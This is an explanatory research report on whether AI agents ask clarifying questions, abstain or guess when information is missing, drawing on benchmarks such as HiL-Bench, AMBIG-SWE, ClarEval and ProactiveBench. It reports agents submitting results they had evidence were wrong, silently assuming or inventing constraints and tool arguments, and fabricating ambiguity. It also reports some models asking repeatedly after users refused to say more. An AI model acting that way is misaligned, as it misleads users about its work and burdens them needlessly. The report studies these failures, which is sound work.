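| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 33% | 30% |

GPT-5 asked by far the most often. GPT-5.5 asked only about a third as often, although it still misplaced roughly three pieces in ten. Asking therefore did not consistently increase from one generation to the next. When the models did ask, they nearly always named the piece in doubt and seldom hedged vaguely.

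To test whether the models' questions tracked their uncertainty, Poelitz and colleagues separately asked the models for a probability for each of the 24 pieces. The questions tracked uncertainty moderately. With pictures, GPT-5's average entropy was 0.99 on turns where it placed no piece, which were mostly questions, and 0.49 on turns where it placed one. The correlation between placing no piece and entropy ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4.1 with pictures to 0.39 for GPT-5 with text.

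That uncertainty was a poor guide to mistakes, though. When a wrong placement was compared with a right one, entropy was higher for the wrong one only 55–67% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Asking whenever entropy exceeded its median would have caught 57–68% of the wrong placements but also interrupted 41–48% of the right ones. With pictures, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where the partner in the recorded game had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of those where the partner had chosen the right one. With text, the difference was too small to be reliable. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the researchers to compare the two kinds of turn.

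The reason may be that vague wording raised the models' uncertainty, while similar-looking pieces barely did. The researchers first rewrote the instructions in steps, from a full description with the piece's number down to "Place the next piece." With each step, accuracy dropped by 15–21 points and entropy rose by 0.3–0.5. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also placed a piece over 20 points less often per step, so they did hold off when the wording was obviously vague. The researchers then kept the instruction the same and added look-alike pieces. Accuracy fell about as steeply, by 12–25 points per step, but entropy barely changed and the models kept placing pieces. They often moved most of their probability to one wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. "Send Dana the revenue" is ambiguous in this second way, because the difficulty appears only when the assistant finds two figures that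 fit.

These results come from three OpenAI models and one puzzle. The replay also reuses the earlier conversation unchanged. The original AI partner rarely asked questions in it, which may have discouraged the newer models from asking. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rates may not apply to OpenAI's current assistants.

### What the user can do without a question

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether people catch the mistakes that a question would have prevented. They showed 210 participants recorded turns from the game. The AI partner had placed the right piece on only 36% of these turns. Participants could see the target and the partner's message, and chose whether to accept the placement. With the original messages, which often only repeated the instruction, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and 79% of right ones, so they could not tell the two apart.

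Adding a precise description of the placed piece, which works much like a stated assumption, cut acceptance of wrong placements to 57% without affecting acceptance of right ones. When the researchers also expressed doubt about roughly half of the wrong placements, using their knowledge of the correct piece, acceptance fell to 36% for wrong placements and only to 74% for right ones. A real assistant doesn't have that knowledge, and when the model's own entropy determined where the doubt appeared, participants accepted 50% of wrong placements and only 60% of right ones. Describing the placement therefore helped even though the assistant couldn't judge when it was wrong, while expressing doubt helped only when the doubt appeared in the right place.

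### Users who answer badly

A user's reply to a clarifying question doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short conversations built from 1,020 ambiguous requests, with the users' replies written by language models. One request is to plan a three-day trip, and the assistant asks about destination, dates and budget. A precise user gives all three. A second user replies vaguely, a third changes the subject, a fourth contradicts themselves about the budget, and a fifth asks for a plan in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower. The sixth refuses to say more and tells the assistant to get on with it. By the researchers' standard, the assistant should answer the precise user and the one who refuses, and keep asking the other four.

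The prompt required models to begin every response by stating whether it was an answer or a clarifying question. The benchmark therefore measures how well they choose between the two, and provides little evidence of how often they would ask without this instruction. The share of correct choices after the user's reply varied greatly with the type of user, as these results for four of the ten models show.

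| Model | Precise | Vague | Contradictory | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 37% | 42% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 82% | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 95% | 92% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 96% | 97% | 15% |

Qwen2.5-7B tended to answer too early, which Luo and colleagues conclude is true of models in general, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to ask too many questions. Both asked again more than half the time after a precise reply, and Gemini did so 85% of the time after the user had refused. Some of these repeated questions may be reasonable, because the benchmark bases the correct choice on the type of user, and the researchers didn't check what each request still lacked. Asking again after a refusal is harder to defend, since another question is unlikely to get an answer.

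Luo and colleagues also report that models get worse as a conversation goes on, but much of the decline seems to come from how they scored the turns. For all ten models, the second-turn score is within a point of the first-turn score multiplied by the accuracy after the user's reply, which suggests that a second turn counted as correct only if the first was too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, chose correctly 75% of the time on the first turn and 75% after the reply, but its second-turn score is 56%.

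The researchers' own method, ClarifyAgent, splits the decision into steps. Separate prompts have the model extract what the user has said, predict which type of user it is, track which details remain open, and then choose. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 58% to 88% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 71% to 88%. But the model predicts from the same six user types that were used to generate the conversations, so real users would probably be harder to handle.

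### Missing visual information

Sometimes the user has to do something before the assistant can answer. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on pictures that hide or obscure what the question is about, such as an object behind blocks or a sketch with only one stroke. The model chose from a list of four possible answers, "I do not know", and requests for help, such as moving the blocks. After a request, it received a new picture and could continue. The researchers removed pictures that models often identified at the first attempt, leaving 7,557 cases.

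The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports that the models identified 80% of the objects when they saw them clearly, but averaged 17.5% when they had to ask first. For objects behind blocks, accuracy fell from 98% to 8%. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 scored zero on these objects and almost never asked anyone to move the blocks. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones in the same family.

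A few small models did make requests more often, but this wasn't good evidence that they had detected what was missing. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna then chose a request 49% of the time, up from 37%. Apparently it would choose almost any alternative to "I do not know". Prompts that hinted at the right request raised average accuracy to only 25.8%, and in 16% of cases the models kept making requests until they ran out of turns.

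Training worked much better. De Min and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which has a model try several responses and strengthens those that earn more reward. A correct answer earned 1, a useful request earned a fixed amount r, and anything else earned nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so a useful request earns more when p is below r. The reward therefore sets the threshold for asking, much as the burden of a question does in the decision rule. With r at 0.75, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 11% to 38.6%, and the model made 1.2 requests per case. With r at 1, a guess could never earn more than a useful request, and the model made 15 requests per case and rarely answered.

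The researchers trained the models only on sketches and cropped photographs, but the behaviour carried over to other kinds of picture. On video frames that didn't yet show the key object or action, Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 12% to 56%. Rewarding requests too highly did not cause problems for every model. With r at 1, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B made only 3.7 requests per case and scored 40.7% overall, though this was still far below the 75% it scored when it could see the objects clearly from the start.

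## Asking for help during long tasks

An agent that works for hours can run into questions that weren't apparent from the request. Suppose the office worker asks her agent to write the company's quarterly report. Half an hour in, the agent opens the regional accounts and finds that the northern office subtracts refunds when customers ask for them, while the southern office waits until it has paid them. The agent can't combine the two regions' figures without knowing which rule the report should follow, and neither the agent nor the worker had any reason to think of this beforehand.

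A wrong guess at that point affects everything the agent does afterwards. If the report takes three hours and the worker notices the mistake only when she reads it, the agent has to redo 150 minutes of work. Even a guess with a 90% chance of being right would delay her by 15 minutes on average, compared with 2 minutes for a question. Ten minutes before the end, the same guess would risk only 10 minutes of work, an average delay of 1 minute, so the agent should guess. Questions are therefore most useful early on, which is also when the agent has read the least and knows of the fewest gaps.

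The risk also grows with the number of guesses. An agent that makes four independent guesses, each 80% likely to be right, gets all four right only 41% of the time.

In ordinary use, agents already make many decisions between user messages. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A language model classified the decisions in each session and attributed to users about 70% of those about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users presumably don't mind leaving most decisions about how to do the work to the agent, but it is hard for the agent to identify the few it should not make alone.

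### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench tests this with 300 tasks in which Trinh and colleagues had annotators plant blockers. In half the tasks, an agent changes a large body of existing code. In the other half, it writes a database query to answer a question. Each task contains three to five blockers, and the annotators stored the answers to them in a list that the agent could not see.

Every blocker had to have a single correct answer that the agent could neither find in the files nor reasonably guess. For example, annotators could not leave out a setting if every experienced programmer would choose the same value for it. The blockers also had to be independent, so that the answer to one did not reveal another. Reviewers checked each task in five or six rounds.

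The researchers ran the agents under three conditions:

1. The agent got the task with its blockers and had no way to ask about them.
2. The agent got all the missing answers at the start.
3. The agent got the task with its blockers and a tool called ask_human, to which it could send questions.

The first two conditions also determined which tasks were selected. Models had to fail a task almost every time without the answers, and at least one model had to succeed almost every time with them.

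A simulated user, the language model Llama-3.3-70B, answered questions sent through ask_human. It compared each question with the list and returned the stored answer if the question was about a specific blocker. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". In a check against human judgements, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. Trinh and colleagues say the agent's instructions told it that a knowledgeable colleague was available and that it should use ask_human for anything it could not resolve from its surroundings.

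An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts produced a correct solution. The last three columns below describe the questions agents asked when they had ask_human.

| Model and type of task | Passed with all answers | Passed with ask_human | Blockers resolved | Questions that were relevant | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32.1% |
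| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 29.9% |

All four models did far worse when they had to find the gaps themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on both types of task, but its score still fell from 91% to 39% on databases and from 69% to 9% on programming.

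These pass rates understate how well the models asked for help, because an agent that resolved three blockers out of four still failed the task. If Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of resolving each blocker in a database task, independently of the others, it would resolve all of them in a four-blocker task in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. The measured pass rate was 39%, so missing about two blockers in five is enough to explain most of the fall in the pass rate.

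To confirm that agents found the blockers during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database tasks without a way to examine the database. The model could still read the task and use ask_human, but it resolved only 11% of the blockers, down from 61%. Contradictions were the least affected because the task description often contained both conflicting statements. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would therefore have missed most of what it needed to know.

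The models failed in different ways. The GPT models averaged between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task. Since each question could resolve only one blocker and the average task had 3.8, they usually asked too few to resolve them all. In one case, GPT-5.4 was supposed to find badges for mentorship but searched for badges of any kind. Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per programming task, but only about a quarter of them were relevant. Trinh and colleagues think programming tasks are harder in this respect because models know so many common solutions that they rely on a familiar one instead of noticing that something is missing. They think models notice more easily when a company's peculiar database definitions are missing.

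Trinh and colleagues also conclude that Claude can tell when it is stuck but doesn't act on it. This would match what Su and Cardie found with ambiguous trivia questions, though the evidence here is thin. The researchers had a language model sort the failures by cause. In 9 of 20 database failures where Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it had clear evidence that its result was wrong but submitted it anyway. However, Claude couldn't have asked for help in those runs because it didn't have the ask_human tool. When it had the tool, the count was 8 out of 20.

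### What Ask-F1 rewards

The last column of the table combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of an agent's questions that are relevant to a blocker. Recall, R, is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. In the researchers' example, an agent asks 50 questions in a task with five blockers and resolves four. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

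The formula gives precision and recall the same weight, which few users would. On a task with four blockers, one agent might ask eight questions, four of them relevant, and resolve every blocker. Another might ask two questions, both relevant, and resolve two blockers. Both would have an Ask-F1 of 67%. If each question takes 2 minutes of the user's time, the first agent uses 16 minutes and can finish the job, while the second uses 4 minutes and will deliver something wrong. If the job would take the user three hours, the first agent is much more useful.

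Ask-F1 also doesn't account for how an agent groups its questions. Asking two questions in one message interrupts a person only once, but ask_human matches each message to at most one blocker, so an agent that combines its questions resolves fewer blockers. An agent that asks the worker "Net or gross, and which meeting?" would get at most one of the two answers. The tool also rejects questions it classifies as too broad, although open questions can be useful.

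HiL-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent can recognize a real gap where guessing would be better than asking. The agent can't guess the answer to any blocker, so asking is the right decision for every planted gap, though the agent loses precision if it asks about other things.

### Newer models

The best models now score higher than those in the table. Trinh and colleagues published a longer set of results in which GPT-5.5, from April 2026, passed 29% of all tasks, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6 and 27% for Opus 4.7. Its lead was much larger on programming tasks, where it passed 32%, compared with 9% for Opus 4.6 and 15% for Opus 4.7. It resolved 55% of the blockers in the programming tasks, and no other model resolved more than 36%.

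By October 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard of Scale Labs, the research group behind HiL-Bench, with 79.67. Muse Spark 1.3 followed with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. Scale Labs doesn't label these scores on its overview page, but in June it ranked models by the share of tasks they passed in at least one of three attempts. If it still does, the best result rose from 29% to 80% in about half a year. By the same rough calculation as before, a model would need to resolve at least 80% of the blockers to reach that level.

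Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), presented it as a step towards personal agents. Meta also has close ties to Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, without voting rights, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to lead Meta's AI work, according to FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*. An independent test would make the top scores more convincing. Still, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored within the margin of error of Muse Spark 1.3, so the improvement isn't confined to Meta.

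It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond this kind of test. Of the 300 tasks, 200 are public, so any developer can study them, and Trinh and colleagues' training experiment showed that a model can learn to score higher. Scale Labs lists a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, which should limit direct practice on the private tasks but doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. Such training would be welcome if it taught agents to ask for help in general, but less so if they learned mainly that tasks with an ask_human tool contain about four planted blockers.

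### How instructions change the number of questions

HiL-Bench tells agents to ask for information they can't find, but the programs people use for coding may not. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several of these programs, including Claude Code with Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but the agents rarely used it. In some cases the program strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to doing the work, which is a problem when information turns out to be missing midway.

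With standard instructions, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code passed 3%. GPT-5.5 had passed 29% in HiL-Bench's own harness, so the same model can do much better or worse depending on the program around it.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions and added an ask_human tool. The version that worked best for Codex told the agent that it must ask or it would fail the task, and forbade it to infer answers from the code. Codex's questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and the share of tasks it passed rose from 7% to 53%. Under the same instructions, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and passed 12% of tasks. Its best result with any instructions was 15%. Claude Code responded more when the instructions stopped allowing it to fill gaps by reading the code, but that change alone made no difference to Codex.

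These instructions suit tasks in which the files never contain the answer. In ordinary work the files often do contain it, and an agent that is not allowed to rely on them would keep asking about things it could have looked up in half a minute. But when only the user knows what she meant, searching further may leave the agent worse off than guessing would.

Good instructions should make an agent ask more questions only when information is missing. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions do this in *AMBIG-SWE*, using 500 reports of software problems. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary that left out most of the detail, including code excerpts and error messages. Agents received either the original or the summary, along with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral set said they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said asking was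 critical to success. The table shows how often they asked.

| Model | Summary, neutral | Full report, neutral | Summary, strong | Full report, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

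Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects when the instructions became stronger. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, whether or not it had the full report. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it programs about as well as Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when told that asking was critical, so the same instruction can evidently have opposite effects on different models.

The researchers counted questions only in an agent's first three turns, because models that didn't ask early rarely asked later. This makes the test a better measure of whether agents notice a vague request than of whether they notice missing information partway through a task. An agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked a good question would count as not having asked.

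### Using the answers

An agent that gets an answer may still not use it well. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full report and a list of the files that needed changing, and said so when it didn't have the information an agent wanted. Every model solved more problems than it had with the summary alone, up to 74% more, but none did as well as it had with the full report.

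Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 recovered up to 80% of the success they had with the full report, while Sonnet 4 recovered only 61%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training makes newer models better at solving problems but not at using what a user tells them. That may be true, but these percentages overstate the problem. Sonnet 4 recovered a smaller share mainly because it did so much better with the full report. With the summary and questions, it solved slightly more problems than Sonnet 3.5 (about 42% versus 40%). Some details missing from the summaries, such as an exact error message, may also be hard to recover in a few questions.

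Asking more questions did not always get a model more information. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per task and solved 46% of the problems, while Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 and solved 42%. Both got nearly the same amount of information by the researchers' measure, which compares the meaning of the text before and after the conversation. Sonnet 4 usually read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, often about technical details that the person reporting a problem might not know.

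Qwen 3 Coder also made poor use of some answers. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway. It solved 40% of the problems where it asked which files to change and 48% of the others. It may have asked about harder problems, so the answers may not have caused the lower rate.

### Gaps that may not be worth a question

Unlike HiL-Bench, LHAW includes gaps that an agent can safely ignore. Pu and colleagues took tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering code repair, online tool use, and office work in a simulated software company. They deleted details such as the goal or an input file, or made them vaguer, and kept 285 altered tasks. A simulated user with access to the changes could answer questions about them.

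The models differed mainly in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked far more than the others and gained a great deal from it. On code repair, it did as well as with the complete instructions. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only a small share of its attempts, but each question improved its results more. Pu and colleagues regard the agents that gain the most per question as the strongest.

However, gain per question can be a misleading goal. Suppose one agent asks a single question and raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points, while another asks four and raises it by 40. The first gains twice as much per question. But if each question takes two minutes and failure would waste three hours, the first agent saves 34 minutes on average (36 minus 2), while the second saves 64 (72 minus 8). The later questions are therefore still worth asking, even though they help less than the first.

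Pu and colleagues also tested whether agents adapt to how much a question would burden the user. They described the user in different ways, from a supervisor with plenty of time to a busy executive. Agents asked the supervisor more questions and got further with the tasks. With the executive, they asked fewer questions, learned more from each one, and failed more often. The decision rule recommends roughly this adjustment in how much to ask, although the agents were responding only to a description of the user.

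Some models often asked about details that made no difference, while those that didn't were much more likely to go ahead on a wrong assumption. Agents also packed several questions into one confusing message or misread the replies. More structured ways of organising an agent's work, such as planning the whole task before acting, did better on tasks that would have failed without the missing information. But they also led to more questions, and simpler methods had the best results overall.

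### What simulated users leave out

All of these experiments use simulated users, which are easier to deal with than people in several ways. The one in HiL-Bench immediately gives the exact answer from the list, no matter how many questions it has already answered. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

Real users sometimes answer an agent's questions incorrectly. If each of four answers has a 90% chance of being right, all four are right only 66% of the time. An agent should therefore check an answer against the files where it can, and go back to the user if the two conflict. HiL-Bench can't reward this, because its answers are always correct and never appear in the files.

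Real users are also sometimes away. An agent that finds a gap in its instructions while the worker is in a meeting has to decide whether to wait, guess, or continue with parts of the report that don't depend on the answer. It might prepare the tables under both refund rules and let her choose when she returns. A test with instant replies can't show whether an agent would do this, and it makes the timing of a question look unimportant.

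HiL-Bench also doesn't model impatience. An irrelevant question lowers an agent's precision but doesn't affect the next reply, whereas a person who has just dealt with five pointless questions may not take the sixth seriously.

In other respects, people are easier to work with than these simulations. A colleague can usually tell what the problem is from a clumsy question that ask_human would reject as irrelevant. People also volunteer information. If the agent asks about refunds, the worker may explain the rule and then remember that the controller has to see the report before anyone else. The HiL-Bench user only answers the question. This difference matters most for unwritten norms, which a person may mention in passing.

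So simulated users could make agents look better or worse than they would with real people. Simulated users are useful for comparing agents under the same conditions, but a pass rate of 80% on HiL-Bench doesn't mean an agent will handle 80% of a company's incomplete tasks correctly.

### How often deployed agents ask

Usage data avoid the problem of simulated users. Anthropic analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, according to a figure caption that MarketNews reproduces. As tasks became more complex, Claude's questions and people's interruptions both became more frequent, but the questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary on the community site of CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but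 barely exist anywhere else* instead reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simpler ones. Both comparisons may well be correct.

According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, 35% of these stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather information for diagnosing a problem, and only 13% were to clarify a vague request. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply technical context that it lacked.

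The usage data count only the times when Claude stopped, not the gaps it missed, so they can be consistent with *HiL-Dynamics*, where Claude Code hardly used its question tool and passed 3% of the tasks. An agent can often offer its user a choice of approaches and still miss that two offices treat refunds differently. Some of the users who interrupted to supply context were probably filling gaps that Claude should have asked about, while others may have spoken up before Claude reached the gap.

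The figures also come from sessions in which somebody was there to answer. Anthropic likewise excluded non-interactive use from its later study of Claude Code, although it makes up a substantial share of total use. An agent running non-interactively may have nobody to ask.

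## Hallucination as a response to missing information

An agent that lacks information and has nobody to ask may make the information up. Whether a question would have helped depends on what is missing. Suppose the office worker's assistant doesn't know whether she wants Dana to have net or gross revenue. Only she knows, and she can answer in one word. Now suppose the assistant knows she wants net revenue but can't open the accounts. The missing information is then a fact, and the worker probably doesn't know the figure by heart either. The assistant should look for it elsewhere, and abstain if it can't find it.

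Both can happen at once. If the assistant asks "Net or gross?" and then can't open the accounts, it has interrupted her for nothing.

### Telling the two apart

When a model gives different answers to the same question, it is evidently uncertain, but the disagreement alone doesn't show why. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, had models look for the reason in the answers themselves. Their method works as follows:

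1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. It then sees the question again together with its ten answers. If the answers address different readings of the question, it should ask the user which one is meant. If they contradict each other about the facts, it should abstain. If they largely agree, it should answer.
3. If it asked, it repeats the process after the user's reply, but this time it can only answer or abstain.

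One of the test questions is who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is. Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer sang on tour. If half the model's answers are "Clayton, on the recording" and half are "Fischer, on tour", the model should ask the user which version they mean. If the answers include five different singers for the recording, the model doesn't know who it was, and asking the user won't help.

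Baan and colleagues used 1,832 questions from *AmbigQA*, of which 58.5% were ambiguous. For each ambiguous question, they picked one reading as the user's intended meaning, and another language model played the user. The table shows the share of answers that were correct for that reading. In the second column of figures, the model received a rewritten question with the ambiguity removed. In the third, it could ask a question, abstain or answer, but didn't see its own earlier answers. The last column gives the lowest and highest results from three versions of the full method.

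| Model | Answer directly | Ambiguity removed | Offered the three options | Shown its ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 34% | 36% | 42% | 42–45% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 45% | 50% | 47% | 55–56% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 25% | 30% | 40–53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 34% | 35% | 41–60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40% | 43% | 43% | 59–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 69% | 67% | 68–70% |

The second column shows how much a perfect clarifying question could help. It would add 10 percentage points for Gemini but less than one for Qwen3-8B, because Qwen3-8B mostly couldn't answer correctly under either reading.

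The scores in the last column are much better, but they exclude every question on which the model abstained. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right out of 100, then learns to abstain on 35 of those it used to get wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 40% to 62%, though it still gets only 40 right. Abstention accounted for most of the gain in the Qwen models, while in Gemini the gain was spread more evenly over the three options. Users benefit from fewer wrong answers, as long as they don't assume the model knows more.

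The models were fairly good at choosing which questions to avoid. Baan and colleagues found that a model's ordinary answer would have been right 37–69% of the time on the questions it answered directly, depending on the model, but only 9–32% of the time on those where it abstained.

The models were poor at choosing between asking and abstaining. Of the questions they asked the user about, 55–64% were ambiguous, compared with 52–55% of those they answered directly. For four of the six models, ambiguous questions made up a larger share of those they asked about when they had not seen their ten answers. Gemini's share was 77% without the answers and 64% with them.

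One likely reason is that models invented ambiguity to explain their own mistakes. If a film has only one version but a model's ten answers name different actors for the same role, the model may conclude that several versions exist and ask which one the user means. The clarifying question then contains a hallucination, which will confuse users who know the film and may mislead those who don't.

The user's reply also often did little to help the model. After the user answered, the entropy of Gemini's answers fell by 54%, but OLMo 3's fell by only 1.7% and the other models' by 14–20%. For example, a reply that specifies which singer the user means is useful only if the model has information about her.

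Without special instructions, the six models asked for clarification or abstained on 3% of the questions. The models are small or old, and Baan and colleagues switched off their extended reasoning because of the cost, so current assistants may behave differently. The method also can't detect a mistake that a model makes consistently, since ten identical wrong answers look the same as ten right ones.

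In the same tests, telling models to answer concisely made their answers up to ten times shorter with little loss of accuracy. But the short answers often dropped phrases such as "the FIFA World Cup was in ...", which show how the model interpreted the question and let a user who meant the Rugby World Cup notice the misunderstanding.

### Invented constraints and tool arguments

The missing information in a factual question is usually the answer, but in a task an assistant may also have to invent part of the instructions before it can start. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) rewrote 750 programming problems so that each lacked its goal or some of its requirements, or used vague words instead of technical ones. They gave the rewritten problems to eleven coding agents, including GPT-5-Coder and Claude Opus 4.1, with instructions to ask about anything unclear and not to guess.

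The failures fell into three types. When agents had only one chance to respond, they most often failed by making a silent assumption. One agent told to "clean up" some data, for instance, deleted every row with a missing value. Other agents noticed a problem but asked a useless question, such as "Can you provide more details?" Others invented a constraint, such as by stating that they would assume the data was already sorted.

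Li and colleagues call this last type a hallucinated constraint. The term is a bit harsh for an agent that announces it will assume sorted data, since the agent has only stated an assumption. But the assumption can easily turn into a hallucination later in the same task. The agent might write "Input must be sorted" in its program's documentation, where the next reader will take it for a requirement.

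When the user wrote "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'", GPT-5-Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. CodeLlama-70B, a much older model, sorted the list in ascending order without mentioning that it had made a choice. ClarEval gives examples of these failures but doesn't count each type, and some of its scores contradict each other, so it is more useful for describing what goes wrong than for ranking models.

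It does show that such guesses rarely succeed. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when the instructions were clear, but only 9% when it had to write code directly from the altered version. It solved the fewest (7%) when the wording was vague, even though nothing seemed to be missing. Guessing probably does less harm in practice, because the tests accept only one behaviour, while many real users would be content with either sort order.

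Invented information can be harder to spot when a model uses tools. To use a tool, a model has to fill in its arguments, the values the tool needs to run, such as a place for a weather service or a time for an alarm. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Ask* that models tend to make up arguments the user hasn't supplied. If a user asks "How is today's weather" without giving a location, a model might enter London, and the service would return a genuine forecast for London. If the user is in Leeds and the assistant says "It will rain where you are this afternoon", the assistant is hallucinating, but checking the forecast against the weather service wouldn't reveal the error.

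Wang and colleagues attribute these hallucinations to the way models learn to predict the next piece of text. This training probably plays a part, since it would encourage a model to fill a blank field in a tool call with a plausible value. It can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same kind of training do sometimes ask for the missing information.

To find out what users leave out, the researchers had ten volunteers write requests for each of 100 real tools, 1,000 requests in all, and sorted the faulty ones:

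| Fault | Share of faulty requests | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 56.0% | An alarm with no time | Ask |
| Several possible meanings | 11.3% | The director of "The Matrix", which exists in several versions | Ask |
| Wrong information | 17.3% | A mistyped password | Ask for the right one |
| Beyond what the tools can do | 15.3% | A request that no available tool can fulfil | Decline |

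A clarifying question would therefore help with about 85% of the faulty requests. In the rest, the user has said exactly what she wants, but the assistant can't do it. Wang and colleagues warn that existing systems may then call an unrelated tool anyway. The volunteers were asked to write their requests and could see a description of the tool as they wrote, so people who don't know what a tool needs may well leave out more.

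As a remedy, the researchers add a step before every tool call in which the model checks whether it has all the information the tool needs. If it doesn't, it must ask for what is missing or say that it can't do the task. This check worked better than the usual ways of prompting agents. It suits tools well because a tool's description lists the required arguments, which the model can compare with what the user said. The model has no such list when the goal of a programming task is vague, or when it has to work out who expects a copy of an email.

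### Why guessing pays in tests

Developers can tell a model not to guess, as Li and colleagues did, but its training may have taught it to guess. Tests of knowledge commonly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring rewards hallucination. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model trained and selected for high scores will learn to guess.

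They propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and each error costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. The penalty plays the same role here as the user's loss from a wrong guess does in the decision rule for asking.

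Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. Under ordinary scoring, the guesser wins 70 to 60. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guesser scores −20 and the assistant that abstains still scores 60.

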